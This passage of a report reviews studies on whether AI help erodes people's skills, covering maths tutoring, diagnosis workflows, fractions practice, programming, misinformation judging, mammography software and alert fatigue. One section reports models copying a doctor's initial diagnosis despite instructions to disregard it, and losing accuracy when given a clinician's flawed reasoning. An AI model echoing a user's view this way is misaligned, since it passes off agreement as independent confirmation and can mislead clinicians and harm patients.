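| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. Pupils with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as pupils without AI, then did about the same in the exam. GPT Tutor's hints therefore seem to have prevented the drop in exam scores without teaching pupils more than a textbook did.

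Pupils who used GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

GPT Tutor was also more accurate than GPT Base, which might explain its advantage. When the researchers asked GPT Base "What is the answer?", the pupils' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time. But GPT Base's logical errors on a practice problem did not significantly lower pupils' scores on the matching exam problem. Bastani and her colleagues conclude that pupils had mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch". Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but if this explanation is right, greater accuracy won't solve the problem, because pupils can also copy correct answers without thinking.

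### Does answering first teach anything?

Unlike GPT Tutor, which changed the kind of help people got, the AI-second workflow has people answer on their own before getting help from the AI. Two older studies tested whether answering first builds skill, as the workflow's supporters expect, and neither found that it helped people learn.

Krzysztof Gajos, a co-author of the carbohydrate experiment, ran the earlier one with Lena Mamykina (*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, 2022). They asked people which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat, and participants met each fact in three different questions. They answered one without help, to show whether they already knew the fact, another with some form of help, and the last without help, to show whether they had learned it. The AI was simulated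 and always right, but participants were told it could be wrong.

| Help from the AI | Participants | Better decisions with the help? | Did they learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before the person answers | 251 | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation after the person answers | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only, before the person answers | 221, then 300 in a repeat | Yes | Yes |

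Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from the AI-second workflow, shown in the middle row. They suggest that people who receive a recommendation can act on it without thinking about the explanation. Someone given only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, still has to work out which meal to choose.

In one comparison condition, people answered without AI and then learned whether they were right and why. Earlier research had found that people learned well this way. The AI-second group also got an explanation after answering, but nobody confirmed whether their answers were correct. Perhaps people learn more from answering first when they find out how good their answer was. If so, a resident would benefit from a supervisor who discusses her diagnosis with her, or from test cases with known outcomes.

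*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) kept the AI's recommendation but changed the explanation. Most AI explanations give reasons for the AI's choice. A contrastive explanation gives reasons why that choice is better than the one the person would probably have made. For the young man whose asthma treatment failed, it would give reasons why another diagnosis fits better than asthma. To produce these explanations, the researchers built a model that predicts a typical person's answer, and used an LLM to put the differences into words.

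In one experiment, 628 people chose exercises to recommend. Those who saw contrastive explanations became better at choosing on their own than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. The experiment compared two kinds of AI help, so it doesn't show that either builds skill better than practice without AI.

Another group had to choose first, and then saw an explanation that contrasted the AI's choice with theirs. How much they learned did not differ significantly from how much people learned when the explanation contrasted the AI's choice with a predicted answer from the start. The group that chose first also felt less competent and less in control.

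Both studies were short and involved simple decisions. Committing to a diagnosis several times a day for years is very different from seeing one fact about avocados, so the AI-second workflow may still build skill in a hospital, but these experiments don't show that it does. The results give more support to tools that supply information and leave the conclusion to the person, like the teaching scribes at Yale that leave out the assessment and the plan.

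### Showing people how they use the assistant

Another approach is to give people full access to an AI and regular feedback on how much they rely on it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with 704 adults in Britain, who practised fractions and then took a test without AI.

Participants solved ten practice problems and saw the correct solution after each one. Most had an LLM assistant beside the problem that explained how to approach it but gave the complete answer only if they asked. The test had six new problems that used the same operations.

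The researchers tested two additions to the assistant:

- Metacognitive feedback appeared after each practice problem. It described how the person had just used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding on the next problems. It did not tell them to ask for less help.
- A points reward gave 10 points for a correct answer if the person had used no AI or had asked only for guidance. They got 5 points if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer. The points had no cash value.

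Four groups practised with the assistant, one with nothing added, one with feedback, one with the reward and one with both. A fifth group practised without AI.

| Group | People | Practice problems where they asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | Not applicable | 68% | 65% |
| Assistant alone | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
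| Assistant and feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| Assistant and reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| Assistant, feedback and reward | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Maier and colleagues report the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so someone who gets 60% of questions right has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. Feedback had an odds ratio of 1.51 on the unaided test, which would raise those odds to about 2.27, or 69% correct. Its odds ratio for requests for full answers was 0.47, so someone who would have asked on 20% of problems (odds of 0.25) would ask on just over 10% (odds of about 0.12).

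The group averages differed less than these examples suggest. Participants without feedback got about 60% of the test questions right, and those with feedback got about 66%, a difference of roughly a third of a question on a six-question test. The odds ratio shows a larger effect because it estimates the change for a person of a given ability. Abilities varied widely, and the average includes people who would get nearly everything right or wrong anyway, whose scores change little with feedback.

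The evidence for even this small gain is not strong. The 95% confidence interval for the test result runs from 0.98 to 2.33, so it just includes 1, which would mean no effect. The result counts as statistically significant because the researchers decided in advance to test only for an improvement. The interval for requests runs from 0.22 to 1.00.

The reward did not significantly change either outcome. Its odds ratio for test scores was 0.76, which points towards worse results but could be chance. People with the reward used the assistant less overall, and Maier and colleagues suggest that the reward gave them a reason to avoid the assistant without helping them judge when it would help. A hospital that only set targets for less AI use might have the same problem.

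People with feedback scored 67% on the test, only two points above people who had practised without AI, a gap small enough to be chance. People who practised with GPT Tutor also ended up about as skilled as those who had no AI help.

The assistant alone did no clear harm either. Its users scored three points lower than the no-AI group, a difference that could also be due to chance. Maier and colleagues think that having to ask for the full answer may have protected these users, because fewer than 40% ever asked. In an earlier fractions experiment that did find harm, 61% of participants said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Everyone with the assistant in the new trial had to ask for the full answer, so the trial can't show how much this small amount of friction helped.

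People who asked for more full answers did worse on the test, but people who were weaker at fractions may have asked more often. The feedback seems to have worked mainly by weakening the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with feedback. Feedback did not make people significantly better at predicting their own test scores.

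Reading this feedback adds friction, but it doesn't require anyone to do anything unaided, so it isn't a check-it-yourself step. It led some people to choose to do more of the work themselves.

### What the best-scoring programmers did

Shen and Tamkin studied skilled workers learning something new. Their main experiment had 52 programmers, 29 of whom had been coding for at least seven years. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library they had never used, which helps a program do several things at once. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

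The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and they had not been significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask what is wrong with a piece of code and are the quiz's closest measure of verification skill. Programmers without AI had typically run into three errors during the tasks, while those with AI had run into one. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned how the library works by fixing these errors themselves.

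Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings of the AI users and found six ways of working.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
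| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over the second task | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The programmers chose how to work, so the better scores may reflect curiosity or talent, and the groups are tiny. The seven who asked only about concepts came closest to using a check-it-yourself step, because they wrote the code and fixed the errors without AI. But the two highest scorers had the AI write the code first and then questioned it about that code. Two people are too few to conclude much from, but their scores suggest that someone can learn from an answer they didn't produce if they work to understand it.

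Some programmers retyped the AI's code instead of pasting it. They took longer but did not score noticeably better on the quiz. If that holds generally, a step that only slows people down won't teach them much.

This experiment shows what people lost by learning with an AI that gave full answers on request. It did not make anyone use the more successful methods, so we don't know whether requiring people to ask questions or write their own code would have raised their scores.

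### Spotting fake news without the chatbot

Two studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested the skill closest to newsroom verification by asking people to judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real. In the first, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 80 people discussed the items with an AI. Their accuracy rose from about 60% to 90%, but it was back at 60% when they judged new items without the AI.

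The second study followed people for four weeks. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, recruited 105 people online and analysed the 67 who completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks. The sessions were two weeks apart, and each had three stages:

1. Participants judged four items alone, two real and two fake.
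2. They discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched Google and argued for the correct answer, then judged them again.
3. They judged new items without the chatbot.

With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. In the unaided stage after the chatbot, people were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, and nearly all of this decline came from failing to spot fakes. In the unaided stage before the chatbot, accuracy was only 6.8 points lower in the last session, and that difference could be chance.

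In their summary, Rani and her colleagues use the larger figure and warn that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation over time. But if people had lost the skill, they should also have done clearly worse at the start of the last session, after two weeks away from the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge that short-term dependence or tiredness may explain at least part of the decline, and that people seemed to recover between sessions. No group did the same task for four weeks without a chatbot, so some of the decline may just be boredom. The study used only 49 news items, and each person judged just a few at each stage.

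People probably did not improve. After three sessions with a chatbot that showed them evidence about each item, they were no better at judging items on their own, though about a quarter came to believe that the AI was teaching them. One participant described the chatbot's fact-checking more accurately: "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive in this process."

This chatbot had no built-in friction to make people do the checking. But its style varied, and people whose conversations included more guiding questions tended to do slightly worse at spotting fakes while using the chatbot, but better on their own afterwards. People who were asked how confident they were tended to do worse afterwards. The researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, so some of these links may be due to chance. They fit the idea that a good teaching question can lower performance at first and raise it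 later, but nobody has yet tested that by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that asks questions.

A reporter's work also differs from this task, in which participants judged whether items were real or fake. The study did not score them on tracing a picture to its source or asking a witness how she knew something. But a reporter who only reads an AI's fact-checks may be in much the same position as these participants, since she sees the results of searches she didn't do.

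### From learners to experts

All these results come from people who were learning or practising something they hadn't mastered, so the results apply most directly to never-skilling. A medical student who asks for a full list of diagnoses misses practice in much the same way as a pupil who asks for the answer to a maths problem. The size of the loss could be very different in medicine, but it would be surprising if the problem disappeared.

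Even experienced people may learn less when they use AI to learn something new. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, those who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. A senior doctor learning to use a new drug, or an editor learning to detect a new kind of fake, might also learn less if an AI supplies the answers.

The disappointing results for answering first may understate how well it preserves an existing skill. Someone who doesn't know that avocados are fatty can't practise remembering it by guessing, but an experienced doctor who writes down her diagnosis before seeing the AI's practises recalling and using what she already knows. She should also benefit from the generation effect, because she produces an answer before reading one. The AI-second workflow might therefore maintain an expert's skill even if it teaches a beginner little. None of these experiments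 tested that, because a test would have to start with skilled people and run long enough for some of them to decline.

Another weakness is that the pupils, the programmers and the people practising fractions were all tested in the same session as they practised. Such tests can't show whether an early benefit lasts even a month, or whether a method that looks useless at first helps people remember for longer. The programmers' motivation also differed from a doctor's. They received a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as they could and had no need to use Trio again. A doctor has patients who depend on her skill, though a full waiting room also gives her reason to hurry.

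None of these studies followed clinicians or journalists over months to see whether friction kept them skilled. The Polish colonoscopy study followed doctors for months but gave none of them an added step. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a wider gap in the evidence, with learning measured in small controlled studies but not in the records of AI use that cover huge numbers of people. A hospital can already count how often its doctors open an AI tool, but those counts don't show how well the doctors would diagnose without it.

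## What the extra steps cost in time, accuracy and compliance

A check-it-yourself step takes up people's time from the first day, and nobody has yet shown that it keeps working doctors or journalists skilled. It may also make their work less accurate if the AI is usually right and they give its answer too little weight. The step achieves little if people rush through it.

### A trial of who goes first

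In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians, in small groups, to an AI-first or an AI-second workflow. Everyone had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case independently and then compare its analysis with the doctor's.

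The AI-first doctors pasted the case into the AI at the start. The AI-second doctors first wrote down their diagnoses, the evidence and the next steps, using ordinary sources such as PubMed and Google. They then gave the AI the case and their answers, read its response, and kept or revised what they had written.

The AI-first doctors scored 85% overall and the AI-second doctors 82%. The AI-second doctors' initial answers, written with conventional resources only, scored 75%. The three-point gap between the workflows could be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a gap of about ten points.

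The difference was clearer in the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, where the AI-first doctors scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). This may be because the AI's advice was good, since the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group. Everett and colleagues suspect that doctors find advice more persuasive when they see it before finishing their own assessment. If so, an AI that gave worse advice could make the AI-first doctors less accurate.

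Seeing the AI's answer second was still much better than not seeing it. After the AI-second doctors read it, their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

| Result | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 27 | 43 |
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Mean time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Mean time without the doctors who broke the procedure | 631 seconds | 723 seconds |
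| Cases finished per doctor | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The 57-second difference in mean time could be due to chance. Six doctors, all in the AI-second group, did not follow the procedure. Excluding their cases widens the difference to 92 seconds, which is statistically significant. But the researchers ran this comparison after the trial, and the exclusion removes some of the faster work from only one group.

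The extra time needed in a busy clinic may be greater than either figure. The AI-first doctors also had to write out several diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, so they had to think about every case. A doctor who would otherwise glance at the AI's answer and sign it would need enough extra time to make a whole diagnosis.

Six doctors in the AI-second group (14%) broke the procedure, even though the researchers paid everyone, demonstrated the procedure and had someone on hand to help. Their lapses included giving the AI the case without their own answers and not starting a new chat for each case. This shows that people depart from a simple routine even in good conditions, although these doctors may still have diagnosed the cases unaided first.

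Everett and colleagues did not test anyone's skill later, so their trial can't show whether the AI-second doctors gained anything lasting from the extra minute or so per case.

### When the AI copies the doctor

In this trial, the AI's opinion was often not independent when the doctor answered first, so patients did not always get the two independent opinions that are one attraction of this order. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group and counted how often the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases where the AI answered first and 48% of cases where the doctor did. The AI's answer included all of the doctor's recommended next steps in 24% and 52% of cases, respectively.

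This is reverse anchoring, in which the AI sticks too closely to the doctor's answer rather than the doctor to the AI's. It happened here despite instructions to the AI to disregard what the doctor had written. A resident who thinks the young man has asthma, and says so when she gives the AI his history, may get the same diagnosis back and take it as confirmation.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, testing eight models at a total of 21 settings. They gave each model 61 published cases, first alone and then with a simulated clinician's reasoning. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models became an average of 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing. Telling the AI that the clinician was unsure recovered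 the lost accuracy in the three models where the researchers tried it.

A simpler remedy is to have the AI answer from the case alone before it sees the doctor's answer, which would add almost no time. Some doctors in the trial may have done this by accident when they broke the procedure by leaving out their own answers.

### Diagnosing before the AI or alongside it

*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using PULSE, an AI agent that searches medical literature and suggests diagnoses. Doctors worked on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. In serial use, five junior specialists diagnosed each case alone, then read PULSE's answer and revised their own. In concurrent use, three other junior specialists and three residents had PULSE's answer beside the case from the start.

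| Doctors | Right first diagnosis with PULSE | Correlation with PULSE's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Five junior specialists, serial use | 48 to 56% | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| Three junior specialists, concurrent use | 45 to 60% | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Three residents, concurrent use | 49 to 62% | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Working alone, junior specialists had averaged 35% and residents 23%, so both methods helped a great deal. Diagnosing first didn't clearly reduce accuracy, but it didn't make the doctors more independent either. Those who had already committed to a diagnosis ended up closer to PULSE's answer than those who saw it from the start. Huang and colleagues suggest that AI evidence strongly sways doctors when it arrives late.

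There were only 11 doctors, so differences between them could explain much of this pattern. The serial group also saw every case twice, so they had a second chance to notice their own mistakes. These scores measure performance with the AI present, so they can't show whether either method preserves skill.

Huang and colleagues also timed doctors working without PULSE, and junior specialists averaged 378 seconds per case. For a doctor who would otherwise accept the AI's answer at once, that may be a better guide to the time an unaided diagnosis adds than the 57 to 92 seconds in Everett's trial.

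### Coloured highlights at Accenture

Researchers from MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested friction on work closer to a journalist's, and described the experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. The participants were 140 Accenture research staff, according to Chakraborty's *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024). They had 70 hours to write two short company summaries, and could consult any source and use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked.

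One group received plain drafts. A second group's drafts had orange marks on statements that might be false and a blue list of material the draft should have included. A third group's drafts also had purple marks on text that was probably correct.

| Highlighting | Omissions found | Time compared with plain drafts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | Not applicable |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
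| Possible errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% longer on one summary, 61% on the other |

People with plain drafts also missed more errors than those with highlighting, 31% more on one summary and 10% more on the other.

Marking the probably correct text made people much slower without helping them find more omissions. The lighter version caused no statistically significant slowdown, but with groups of about 47 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers also produced the highlights partly by hand, and the reported times don't include that work. A newsroom would need software that could do it reliably, or a colleague with time to do it.

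The experiment measured people's work with the AI's draft in front of them. It did not test whether they later became better at spotting errors in unmarked text. People who had seen highlights were no more likely than the others to say they knew which errors to look for.

Accenture supplied the participants and the experimental tool, and helped to run the study. Arnab Chakraborty is its chief responsible AI officer, and Accenture sponsors *Fortune*, which published his commentary. Accenture helps clients adopt AI, so it has an interest in finding that a small addition makes AI safer. Still, Chakraborty reports that participants took longer with the heaviest highlighting. In BusinessThink's *In praise of friction*, Professor Gosline of MIT, apparently describing the same experiment, says that friction improved accuracy "without meaningfully increasing task time", which is true only of the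 lighter highlighting.

### A read-first rule from 1998

American radiologists got an official version of the AI-second workflow in June 1998, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a program that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The approval record, FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, describes the program as drawing attention to these areas after the radiologist completes an initial reading.

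The FDA (1998) describes the procedure in a paper written to help its staff answer questions from the public. The radiologist reads the mammogram as usual, switches on the program, and looks at the areas it marks. She then goes back to the original images to see whether she missed anything there. In the manufacturer's studies, the program raised detection from about 80 of every 100 cancers to almost 88.

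Looking at the marks made by computer-aided detection software can slow radiologists down, although the developers suggested it would not. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) cites one study in which it added 19% to reading time and another in which the average rose from 25 to 45 seconds. In the paper's own sample of 1,832 ordinary readings by ten radiologists, each additional mark lengthened a typical reading by 4.35%, although the researchers had expected readers to ignore the marks when there were many. A reading that took two minutes with no marks would take about five seconds longer with one. The 20 readers in *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, however, worked faster with the software.

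Use of computer-aided detection software for mammograms spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, began paying more for its use in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. They caught 85.3% of the cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

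Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and radiologists may have used the software on harder cases. They estimate that the software costs American health care more than $400 million a year. If it added 20 seconds to each reading, it would take up roughly 140,000 hours of radiologists' time a year, based on their figures for the number of mammograms and the share read with software.

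It is hard to know whether the read-first rule failed or radiologists didn't follow it. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* states that radiologists generally look at the software's marks after interpreting the mammogram themselves. But Lehman and colleagues compared readings with and without the software, so they can't show what happened when radiologists looked at the marks too soon. AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* reports a small study in which it looked promising to hide the marks at first, which suggests the order of the two steps can matter.

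The software was also poor. Even on the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, it would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and produce 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who have to dismiss that many false marks may well dismiss the mark that points to the extra cancer too.

Today's AI is far better than the computer aids of 1998, which changes both the benefit of a read-first rule and the time it takes. In 1998, reading unaided was already the radiologist's job, and using the computer added work. When an AI can draft the whole diagnosis, the unaided reading becomes the extra work, and requiring it gives up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

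### Checks that become clicks

Hospitals have long used a much smaller extra step, an alert that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug that may interact with another. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of these alerts, with a range of 49 to 96% across health systems.

The same review describes a large teaching hospital whose new system averaged 48 alerts per admission. The hospital later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered. It replaced the system with a more selective one that produced 75% fewer alerts, which doctors accepted more readily.

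Alert fatigue occurs when people see so many warnings that they stop paying attention to them. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding alerts can become a habit, so that clinicians also miss the ones that could have prevented harm. In a study of British hospitals cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and those with many alerts may have had busier shifts.

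A high override rate doesn't prove that people have stopped thinking. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the alert may be a duplicate, or that the clinician may know a good reason to ignore it. Hospitals sometimes ask for that reason, but giving it can become a routine click too. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, an alert about blood pressure treatment for patients with kidney disease appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 188 of those overrides, they chose "will review chart" from a list of reasons. Many of them probably did review the chart, but they could choose that reason in a second without doing so.

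A required first answer could also become a formality. On a busy night a resident can type "infection" each time, and the software will record that she has complied. People already rate forcing designs as more complex in experiments that last a few minutes, so they have a reason to look for shortcuts when the requirement is permanent. A hospital could watch for first answers that take three seconds or hardly vary between patients. The surest check is to have a supervisor read some of the answers and ask about them, but that takes the supervisor's time as well.

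### What the time buys

As an illustration, suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and makes her own diagnosis before she opens the AI. If this adds 57 to 92 seconds per case, as it did in Everett's trial, she spends an extra 19 to 31 minutes a day. If she does it for only one case in ten, she spends an extra 2 to 3 minutes a day.

To estimate how much time it takes to catch one error, let t be the length of the step, e the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and c the share of those errors that the step catches:

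time per error caught = t ÷ (e × c)

Suppose a checking step takes 90 seconds and catches a fifth of the AI's errors, close to the share that the forcing designs recovered for ingredient choice in the carbohydrate experiment. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, a doctor catches one error per 100 cases, which takes 2.5 hours of checking. At an error rate of 1%, catching one error takes 500 cases and 12.5 hours.

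Most hospitals would think 12.5 hours well spent if the error was a missed cancer, but not if it was a wrong billing code. The true figure may also be higher, because the calculation doesn't subtract the correct AI answers that people reject after taking the step.

Checking a quotation takes much less time per error caught than the doctor's check. If a reporter needs 30 seconds to search for a quotation in the original, and the search exposes every invented one, an error rate of 1% means 50 minutes of work for each invented quotation caught. The total is lower because each search is shorter than the doctor's check and because, on this assumption, the search misses no invented quotations.

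As AI improves, e falls and each error caught takes more checking time, so by this formula alone nearly every check-it-yourself step will eventually look like a waste of time. But the formula counts only the errors that the step catches at the time. It leaves out the errors a doctor catches next year because she has stayed in practice, and the patients she treats correctly when the system is down. The second benefit depends on how often the system fails, not on how accurate the AI is. Nobody can add either benefit to the calculation yet, because nobody has measured how much skill a step preserves.

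### Which cases to sample

Doing the step on a random tenth of cases cuts the total time by 90% but catches only a tenth as many errors, so each error caught still takes 2.5 hours in the example. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to protect patients. It makes sense for practice, since a doctor may not need to diagnose every case alone to stay good at it. It would also give the hospital a regular record of how well she diagnoses without help, because she commits to an answer before she sees the AI's.

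To catch each error in less time, a hospital has to choose the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose a tenth of cases contained half of the AI's errors, and the hospital could identify them. With an overall error rate of 5%, the AI would be wrong in a quarter of the chosen cases, and the same 90-second step would take 30 minutes per error caught. A hospital could also choose by risk. Zhai and colleagues recommend friction at high-risk points in clinical work. Stackpole reports a similar approach at Accenture in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*. Staff answer four questions about the risk of each of the company's own AI projects, and the riskier ones get more oversight.

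A hospital could add friction to high-risk decisions and choose a few other cases at random for practice. The software should pick the practice cases, so that a tired doctor can't save her unaided work for the easiest patients. It should also hide the AI's answer in those cases until she has recorded her own. A senior doctor could never read 20 first answers a day from each trainee but might manage two, and that review would make it harder for trainees to treat the step as a routine click.

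If, for example, one case in ten were diagnosed without AI, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would make about ten unaided diagnoses a week. That might be plenty for common conditions. A rare disease might not appear among them for years, so she would have to practise recognising it on stored cases.
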